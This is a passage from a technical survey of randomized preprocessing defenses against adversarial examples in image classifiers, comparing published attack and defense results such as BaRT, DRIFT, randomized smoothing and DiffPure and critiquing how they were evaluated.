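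AutoAttack, the standard test for deterministic networks, did worst. Its component attacks usually stop as soon as the network misclassifies the image. Against a random defense, that mistake may come from one lucky draw, and the network will often classify the same image correctly the next time.

Adding adversarial training to the defense raised accuracy on Imagenette only from 6.3% to 8.7%, probably because the 50-step attack used in training was too weak. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy to 41.3%, still below the 45.3% that Mądry and colleagues' method reached without any transformations.

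*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) still lists BaRT among the few defenses that resist attacks designed for them, and cites 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That figure appears to come from the 29.9% in the table. If so, it is the accuracy of the tuned defense, not the original BaRT, and an adversarially trained network does about 15 points better.

### Compression with random distortion

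Qiu and colleagues wanted to defeat BPDA and EOT. They reasoned that BPDA works because earlier defenses return an image close to the one they receive, and that moving pixels far and at random would make the identity function a poor substitute for the defense. They combined a random step of this kind with a modified form of JPEG compression, which has no useful gradient. The random step was either Xie and colleagues' resizing and padding or a new distortion that stretches and squeezes the cells of a grid laid over the image.

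Qiu and colleagues tested both versions with Inception-v3 on 100 ImageNet images that it had originally classified correctly. Under BPDA combined with EOT, using 30 draws per step, compression with grid distortion kept 58% accuracy and compression with resizing kept 54%. Targeted attacks succeeded on 7% and 9% of images, respectively. The attack allowed a root-mean-square perturbation of up to 0.05, a limit taken from the 2018 paper. This limit was unusually large, and it appears to be the misprinted figure, ten times what the 2018 attack had actually used. Most images survived such large changes, which gave reason to suspect that the attack on the new defenses was too weak.

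Another of their own attacks, a cruder one, confirms this. It ignored the compression, averaged gradients over the random distortion alone, and tested the resulting images on the full defense. After 50 rounds, accuracy had fallen to 20% for the version with resizing and 40% for the version with the grid. After 10,000 rounds, which took about 20 hours, accuracy was 8% for both, and roughly nine in ten targeted attacks had succeeded.

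Qiu and colleagues consider this attack impractical because it takes so long, and they propose compressing the image two or three times. With three passes, the attack did not reach 50% success within 10,000 rounds. But the attack never includes the compression in its search, so this result mainly shows how well compression works against an attacker who ignores it.

BPDA with EOT failed, by their own explanation, because the distortion moves pixels too far for the identity to approximate it. Once the random draw is fixed, the grid distortion has an exact derivative, as resizing does. A better attack would use that derivative for the distortion and the identity only for the compression, and would still apply both steps in the forward pass. The 2018 attack used the identity for JPEG compression and the exact derivative for random resizing, though on separate defenses.

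### Training the gradients to disagree

By contrast, *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) does not hide its gradients. It places four small, trainable, differentiable filters in front of an existing network, and each adds a small learned correction to the image. A training penalty pushes the gradients through different filters apart, so that an attacker who averages over them gets little useful direction. The penalty is the squared cosine similarity between two gradients, which is 1 when they lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular.

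They tested it on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and 40 attack steps. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of their four networks.

| Defense | Attack | ResNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | PGD with BPDA and EOT | 0 | 0 |
| BaRT | PGD with BPDA and EOT | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| DRIFT | PGD with BPDA and EOT | 60.2 | 64.2 |
| DRIFT | PGD with EOT | 53.8 | 56.7 |
| DRIFT | AutoAttack with EOT | 50.1 | 54.9 |

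The BaRT figures come from an outside test on ImageNet by Guesmi and Shafique and are far below the original 36%. But the test used five transformations instead of ten, and their version of BaRT classified only 51% of clean images correctly on the ResNet, compared with 65% in the original. Guesmi and Shafique were also promoting a competing defense.

The best figures for DRIFT come from the weaker attack, which uses a substitute for DRIFT's filters. The filters are differentiable, so an attacker doesn't need a substitute, and plain EOT lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points more on all four networks. Against AutoAttack with EOT, the four networks kept between 48% and 55% accuracy. These numbers are still high for ImageNet, but they come from Guesmi and Shafique's own tests.

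Their theory has limited bearing on such attacks because it bounds how well a perturbation built through one filter transfers to the others, whereas an EOT attacker builds one perturbation through all of them. Perpendicular gradients do not prevent this. If the gradients through the four filters are perpendicular and equal in length, a step along their sum raises all four losses, each by half as much as a step of the same L2 size aimed at that filter alone. In this linear approximation, the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large. Real networks are not linear, so the attacker may need a larger one, but undefended networks usually fail at perturbations far smaller than 4/255.

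Under EOT, the same filters kept 3.7% accuracy on the ResNet without the penalties and 53.8% with them. Sitawarin and colleagues had found that EOT fails when gradients vary a lot between draws, and DRIFT's training increases that variation. The improvement could be real robustness, or it could come from the same weakness in EOT that made the Sitawarin team's tuned defense look 71% accurate. Forty steps are too few to tell, since their attack needed more than a thousand. Because there are only four filters, a tester who knows how often the defense uses each one could also compute the exact average gradient, which would remove the sampling noise.

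Guesmi and Shafique checked for obfuscated gradients on ViT-B/16 by comparing the slopes they measured in random directions with the slopes predicted from the gradient. They found median gaps between 0.005 and 0.008, which they considered small. But the gradient's median length was 1.67, so for a 224 by 224 image the slope in a random direction is typically only about $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 0.004. The gaps are as large as the slopes, so the check does not show that the gradient was accurate. It also used the same random draws on both sides of the comparison, so it could not detect disagreement between draws.

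### What another layer does to an evaluation

Adding a transformation can raise measured accuracy either by removing perturbations or by making the attack worse at finding them, and the accuracy figure can't distinguish the two. Searching for better combinations makes this problem worse, because keeping whichever scores best against a fixed attack favors combinations on which that attack works badly. The tuned defense of Sitawarin and colleagues may be an example. They chose its settings using shortened attacks, and it scored 71% against the EOT baseline, while the rebuilt BaRT with differentiable transformations scored 26% against a similar attack. A long attack reduced the tuned defense's accuracy to 6%.

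Each added layer also makes a defense harder to test. The attacker needs the layer's derivative or a good substitute for it, and a random layer requires more samples and more attack steps. One version of ME-Net takes about a second to process each image, and Tramèr and colleagues estimated that adversarial training with it would take around ten years on a single processor, so they did not try it. Researchers may therefore never run the test that would break a slow defense.

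Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that random defenses use only differentiable transformations, so that testers can at least work with exact gradients. DRIFT meets that condition, which makes its claims much easier to check than BaRT's were. Tramèr and colleagues recommend breaking a complicated defense into its components, because usually only one or two matter and an attack on those is simpler and stronger. Designers can do the same by removing one layer at a time and attacking what remains. If accuracy rises when a layer is put back, the increase counts as robustness only if it persists after the attack is adapted to that layer.

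## Whether the randomness did any work, 2018 to 2026

In their 2018 attacks on cropping and random resizing, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over 30 random draws at every step. Many researchers concluded that a random defense at least multiplies the attacker's computation by forcing this averaging. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) tested this by rerunning published attacks with a single draw per step.

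### The same attacks without averaging

They used the original attack code for five defenses and changed only the number of steps, the step size and the number of draws. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

| Defense | Original attack (steps × draws) | Success | Steps with one draw each | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
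| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 98.4 |
| Detector based on noise | 100 × 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

The attack on random resizing used 200 gradients instead of 30,000. K-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, makes no random choices, but its attackers averaged over random noise because the defense makes the gradient jagged.

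The cropping row covers only one of the five transformations that Guo and colleagues studied. Gao and colleagues did not rerun the attacks on TVM or quilting, so their experiment does not show whether averaging mattered for those two defenses. Averaging did help Tramèr and colleagues attack ME-Net, which, like TVM, drops random pixels.

The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives the cropping budget as a root-mean-square change of 0.05. Athalye and colleagues printed the same figure, probably by mistake for 0.005. If the rerun used the larger budget, its 99.0% is less impressive. The appendix also gives the smallest size in random resizing as 200 pixels, where Xie and colleagues used 299. If that is not a misprint, the attack beat a more random defense than the original.

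### Why many small steps average by themselves

An attack adds up its steps, so errors in different directions cancel even if each step uses only one draw. In the earlier example of a pixel with a noisy gradient, a single draw gave the right sign 58% of the time. Suppose the attacker moves this pixel by 0.001 per step within a budget of 0.031, and its average gradient stays the same. The pixel moves toward the correct edge of the budget by an average of about 0.16 of a step at a time and gets there after roughly 200 steps. It then stays, on average, less than three steps from the edge, so the attacker gets over 90% of the change the budget allows in that direction.

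Large steps lose this benefit. If each step is more than twice the budget, the latest draw alone determines which edge the pixel moves to, and at any moment 42% of such pixels are on the wrong edge. This is why Gao and colleagues ran the cropping attack with steps one hundredth of the original size.

For random resizing, though, they kept the original step size of 0.1, more than three times the budget of 0.031. With steps this large and the sign update they describe, the attack can have done hardly any averaging across steps. It still succeeded on every image, so the gradients for different sizes and positions must largely agree. The FGSM results of Xie and colleagues had already suggested this in 2017.

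### When averaging does help

Gao and colleagues tested how much randomness a defense needs before averaging gradients over several random draws helps an attack. They compared attacks that used the same total number of gradients. Against random rotations of up to 90 degrees either way, 50 steps with one draw per step did exactly as well as 10 steps with five. Against the noise injection from the Barrage of Random Transforms, 100 steps with one draw and 10 steps with ten both succeeded on nearly every image.

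The result changed with heavier noise. Randomized smoothing, a defense discussed below, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel and takes a majority vote over many noisy copies. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25 on the 0 to 1 scale, single-draw attacks did well if they ran long enough. At 0.5, a targeted attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps and ten draws, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps and one draw.

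The drifting pixel suggests why. If its gradient were ten times as noisy, it would drift a tenth as fast and stray about ten times as far from the edge. The attacker would need about a hundred times as many steps, each a tenth as large. Averaging can also take less time for the same number of gradients, because an attacker with enough hardware can compute the draws in parallel but has to take the steps one after another.

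Guesmi and Shafique found that averaging gradients over more random draws made attacks on DRIFT, their defense with four trained filters, much stronger. Going from 5 to 20 draws per step lowered its accuracy by about 6 points at a budget of 1/255 and about 19 points at 4/255 and 8/255. They kept the number of steps fixed, so the stronger attack also used four times as many gradients. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether extra steps would have worked equally well.

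Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, had already compared how noisy the gradients of random defenses were with how well those defenses resisted plain PGD. An undefended network resisted 29.2% of attacks. Activation pruning, whose gradient hardly varied, resisted 29.4%, and even heavy dropout, which switches off 70% of the neurons in a layer, resisted only 32.6%. Their own defense had the noisiest gradient and resisted 69.7%.

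That defense replaces parts of the network with up to 30 parallel copies, each with its own trained weights, and picks one copy at random for each image. The copies may have different weaknesses, whereas noisy versions of one network mostly share the same ones. Wang and colleagues report that the defense also withstood attacks that took the randomness into account, which matters because resistance to plain PGD alone would be weak evidence.

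### Robustness and invariance

Gao and colleagues also argued that a random preprocessing defense cannot protect a network that has learned to cope with it. A classifier $F$ is invariant to a random transformation $t_\theta$ if it gives the same answer whatever the draw $\theta$:

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } x$$

If a network's predictions are exactly invariant to the random transformations, any image that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one, so the attacker can ignore the defense. Designers still aim for invariance, because without it the transformations greatly reduce accuracy on clean images. Guo and colleagues retrained on transformed images, Xie and colleagues chose transformations that ImageNet networks already tolerate, and many defenses take a vote over several random transformations.

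The hope in 2017 was for a network that is stable on clean images and unstable on adversarial ones. That is possible in principle, and Gao and colleagues name it as a goal for future defenses. Networks were unstable on adversarial images made by attackers who ignored the transformation. But an attacker who includes the transformation can look for perturbations to which the network responds as consistently as it does to clean images.

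### A one-dimensional model

Gao and colleagues illustrate the argument with a classifier whose input is a single number $x$. The two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common, and $x$ is normally distributed around $y$ with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier outputs $+1$ when $x$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. The attacker can move $x$ by up to $\epsilon$ and always moves it toward the opposite class.

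The rule is right with probability $\Phi(1)=0.841$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\epsilon=0.5$, it stays right with probability $\Phi(0.5)=0.691$. Robust accuracy, as they define it, counts only the examples that the classifier got right before the attack:

$$\frac{\Phi(1-\epsilon)}{\Phi(1)}=\frac{0.691}{0.841}=0.822$$

Now add a random defense, which shifts every input by a normally distributed amount with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma=1$. The shifted inputs have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}=\sqrt2$, and their centers move to 0 for the negative class and 2 for the positive class. If the rule stays the same, it gets 92.1% of the positive class right but only half of the negative class. Its robust accuracy is

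$$\frac{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sqrt2)+\Phi((2-\epsilon)/\sqrt2)}{\Phi(0)+\Phi(2/\sqrt2)}=\frac{0.362+0.856}{0.500+0.921}=0.857$$

By this measure, the defense has made the classifier more robust. Retraining on shifted inputs then moves the threshold from 0 to 1, which gives $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt2)/\Phi(1/\sqrt2)=0.638/0.760=0.839$. Finally, a majority vote over many draws cancels the noise and restores the original rule, with its original 0.822. The percentages look different when they include every example:

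| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, examples first classified correctly | Accuracy under attack, all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random shift | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Random shift, retrained, with voting | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Out of 1,000 examples, the undefended rule classifies 841 correctly without an attack and 691 under attack. With the random shift, it classifies 711 correctly without an attack and 609 under attack. The attack succeeds less often against the defended rule, causing 102 new errors instead of 150, because the random shift has already caused many of the errors. The random shift lowers accuracy both with and without an attack, and each step back toward invariance raises both.

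The effect is even larger in the paper's example, which uses $\epsilon=1$. Robust accuracy, measured only on examples classified correctly without the attack, is 59.4% without the defense, 70.4% with the random shift and 65.8% after retraining. One passage in the appendix prints 67.7% for the random shift, but the formula gives 70.4%. Over all examples, accuracy under attack is exactly 50% in every case, so the differences come entirely from clean accuracy.

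Gao and colleagues prove more generally that, in this model, moving the threshold toward its best position makes the defended classifier agree more often with the undefended one and strictly lowers its robust accuracy. Their proof sets both $\epsilon$ and $\sigma$ to 1. At those values, accuracy under attack over all examples is 50% wherever the threshold is, so robust accuracy falls only because clean accuracy rises. The model therefore supports their view that the random shift gives no real protection, but "trade-off" is not quite the right word, because the defender gains nothing in return for the lost clean accuracy.

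The model also assumes that the defense uses the same random draw before and after the attack. Real defenses draw again for each image, and a second draw can turn a right answer into a wrong one even without an attacker. With fresh draws at $\epsilon=0.5$, robust accuracy is about 75% for the random shift and 72% after retraining, both below the 82.2% without a defense.

The model has only one number and one threshold, so moving $x$ toward the other class brings it closer to misclassification under every random shift. It is therefore a poor guide to defenses such as random switching, whose variants may be vulnerable to changes in different directions.

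### Retraining real networks

Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real networks. They defended a ResNet-34 on Imagenette with up to six transformations from the Barrage of Random Transforms and attacked it before and after retraining it on transformed images. Retraining brought clean accuracy back above 90%, and the same attack, which used no averaging, then succeeded on nearly every image.

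They also ran targeted attacks on randomized smoothing for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, 100 steps and 20 draws per step. The table gives percentages.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy before retraining | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4 | 83.6 | 52.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.25 | 14.7 | 77.9 | 1.1 | 29.5 |
| 0.50 | 12.3 | 71.1 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
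| 1.00 | 10.1 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 12.3 |

The attack's failure before retraining is little evidence of robustness because, as in the one-dimensional model, the defense looked most robust when it was useless. At $\sigma=1$, the network had 10.1% accuracy on ten classes, which is no better than guessing, and an attacker can hardly control the output of a network that barely responds to its input.

The results in the last column are better for the defense than their argument implies. After retraining, the attack's success rate still fell from 63.1% to 12.3% as the noise increased. Perturbations against the noisier networks also looked smoother, which Gao and colleagues attribute to training on noise smoothing the network's gradient. Training can therefore make the network itself somewhat resistant, although clean accuracy fell by 27 points over the same range.

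### What more randomness costs the attacker

Sharad, Truong and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in an earlier study, *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018). They tested the random cropping of Guo and colleagues alongside two defenses that add random noise to every pixel. The first, region-based classification, normally takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image, but they attacked a version that uses only one. The second, their own randomized squeezing, adds noise and then reduces the number of color levels.

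They ran targeted attacks with full knowledge of each defense on 100 ImageNet images and recorded the probability the network gave the attacker's label. Without randomness, the attacks raised this probability to 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps. The table shows how many steps it took to reach 0.6 with randomness.

| Defense | Steps |
|---|---|
| Cropping, depending on crop size | 20, 35 or 50 |
| Region-based classification, noise up to 0.1 | 35 |
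| Region-based classification, noise up to 0.2 | 100 |
| Randomized squeezing, noise up to 0.1 | 45 |
| Randomized squeezing, noise up to 0.2 | 140 |

Doubling the noise roughly tripled the number of steps and required larger perturbations, but the attack still broke all three defenses. Without randomness, a normalized L2 change below 0.02 was enough for a confident wrong label, while the two noise defenses required more than 0.025 at the lower noise level and more than 0.035 at the higher one.

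Sharad and colleagues suggest that this extra difficulty could be enough protection when attackers have little time or can make only very small changes. The delay seems too short to rely on, since 140 steps is far fewer than the 1,000 that Athalye and colleagues used in 2018. The need for a larger perturbation is a more lasting gain, but 0.035 is still well below the 0.06 at which Guo and colleagues compared their defenses.

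Their tests with attackers who did not know about the defense also show that little of the benefit came from randomness. Random noise alone raised a network's average accuracy over nine attacks from 2.8% to 67.8% and lowered its clean accuracy from 69.7% to 64%. A fixed 2 by 2 median filter did just as well, with 68.1% under attack and 65.4% on clean images.

### Attackers who can try again

Randomness can also help an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one mistake. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor". If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$, the chance that it does so $N$ times in a row is $p^N$. A fixed classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help.

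Suppose a fixed defense and a random one each classify 95% of attacked images correctly on the first try. The fixed defense fails on the same 5% however many times the attacker submits them. If the random defense has a 95% chance of classifying each image correctly on each try, it will classify only about 36% of them correctly on all 20 tries ($0.95^{20}\approx0.36$). This is an extreme case, because in practice most images are classified correctly either nearly always or almost never.

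Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomized smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes. They compared random noise with noise that stayed the same for every query. With enough tries, the random version did worse than the fixed one at every vote size tested, even with 100 copies per vote. The gap was smaller for larger votes because their outcomes vary less.

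This is the opposite of the rule Athalye and colleagues used for random resizing, which counted an image as broken only if the attack worked in all ten trials. Which rule fits depends on the attacker's aim. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an upload filter needs one success, but someone altering a road sign wants nearly every passing car to misread it.

### Removing the randomness

Lucas and colleagues then asked whether randomness helps when the attacker has full knowledge and gets one try. They took three random defenses, made each deterministic by using the same random seed for every prediction, and attacked both versions with PGD.

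For randomized smoothing, the randomized and deterministic versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies of the image. The two versions were also nearly identical for a defense that adds noise to an image and then refines it with an energy-based model, a network that scores how natural an image looks. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the vote and the refinement provided the protection, and that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust defense.

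DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, fits this conclusion less well, because about a quarter of its accuracy depended on the noise changing. It kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns gave 83%, and three were enough to match the accuracy with fresh noise.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) offers a likely reason. For diffusion defenses, the gradient averaged over random draws had a mean correlation of only 0.17 with the gradient for the draw the defense would actually use. That is far above chance, since two unrelated directions for a CIFAR-10 image typically have a correlation of about ±0.02. But it is still low enough that an attacker who has to prepare for every draw is much worse off than one who knows the draw in advance.

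This is a real benefit of randomness as long as the draws stay fresh and secret. Its size is uncertain because Wesego and Rooshenas later used a stronger attack to reduce DiffPure's accuracy to far below 88%.

Fixing the seed also makes a defense easier to test. Lucas and colleagues searched a grid of points in one- to six-dimensional slices of the space around each image and compared the results with PGD's. On an undefended network, a single PGD run found 92% of the images that any method found vulnerable, and the grid found 98%. On the k-winners-take-all defense, PGD found 63% and the grid found 95%, which shows that the gradient was misleading. With a random defense, the same point may fool the network on one try and fail on the next, so the comparison is much harder to interpret.

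### Randomized smoothing and its certificates

The strongest case for random noise is that it can support a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies of an image receive the winning label, then after any change of L2 size $r$ the share is still at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

The distributions of noisy copies of the original and changed images overlap so much that the share of copies voting for the original label can fall only gradually. If that share is $p$ for the original image and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share stays above one half for every change smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, so no attack within that radius can change the label.

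If $\sigma=0.5$ and 90% of the copies agree, the radius is about 0.64. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph, that is a typical change of 0.0017 per value, less than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale and about a third of the change that Athalye and colleagues needed against the transformations of Guo and colleagues. The noise also lowers accuracy. The ResNet-50s that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter trained reached 67% accuracy on ImageNet at $\sigma=0.25$ and 57% at $\sigma=0.5$, compared with 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

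The guarantee applies to the exact average over all possible noise, which is fixed for a given image. *Stochastic Security* (2020) makes the general point that a classifier defined as an average over random transformations is deterministic. Random draws are needed only to estimate that average.

A fixed seed invalidates this estimate. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can tailor the image to those particular noisy copies, so the sample no longer represents all possible ones, and Lucas and colleagues note that the certificate no longer holds. In their experiments PGD gained nothing from knowing the noise, but the certificate must also cover untried attacks.

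In the one-dimensional model, smoothing leaves the original rule unchanged, so it adds no robustness. With $\sigma=1$, the classifier labels $\Phi(0.8)$, or 79%, of the noisy copies of an example at $x=0.8$ as $+1$. The certified radius is 0.8, the same as the example's distance from the threshold before smoothing. For real networks, some of the benefit of smoothing comes from training on noisy images, which makes the networks less sensitive to small changes.

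Certificates also cover only changes of the stated size. Sharad and colleagues point to a later attack, Shadow, that makes larger changes people still can't see and gets a false certificate for the wrong label.

### Attackers with few queries

Randomness still makes attacks harder for anyone who can only send images to a model and read its answers. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), a blog post about the same research, acknowledges that random defenses hinder such attackers when they can send only a few queries. But unless the defender keeps changing the preprocessing, an attacker may be able to work it out and do the averaging on their own computer.

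Dashtbani and colleagues rely on randomness because a wider range of random factors in their defense forces the attacker to average more queries. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) instead rejects a random version of its defense, which distorts the reported scores to trap query attackers. An attacker could repeat a query until two different answers appeared and keep the larger loss, which tracks the true loss. This would take only about five times as many queries. Javeri and colleagues chose a fixed distortion for much the same reason.

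### Defenses that still rely on the cost of averaging

Some recent designs rely on the 2017 argument almost unchanged. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) defends vision transformers that save computation by discarding unimportant parts of an image. An attacker can alter the image so that the network keeps nearly everything, which wastes time and energy. MOAT resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, applies a 3 by 3 median filter and compresses the result as a JPEG.

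Against an attack that ignored these steps, MOAT reduced the extra computation the attack caused on one network, DeiT-Small, from 60.6% to 7.5% of the maximum possible. The defense added only 0.15% to the network's own computation, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.5% to 76.5%.

Goyal and colleagues argue that random resizing would force attackers who know about the defense to use EOT and much more computation, and that JPEG compression would block the gradient. They did not run such an attack. The 2018 methods apply directly to each of the three steps, and the rerun by Gao and colleagues suggests that random resizing would add little computation.

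*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) compared random Gaussian noise with JPEG compression, which has no randomness, as defenses for AI agents that process images of online shop pages. With Gaussian noise, accuracy was 39.6% when the attacker did not know about the defense, and 12.1% when the attacker knew about it and averaged over just two noise draws per step. With JPEG compression, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% when the attacker knew about the defense. The uncertainty ranges for the two defenses overlap in both cases.
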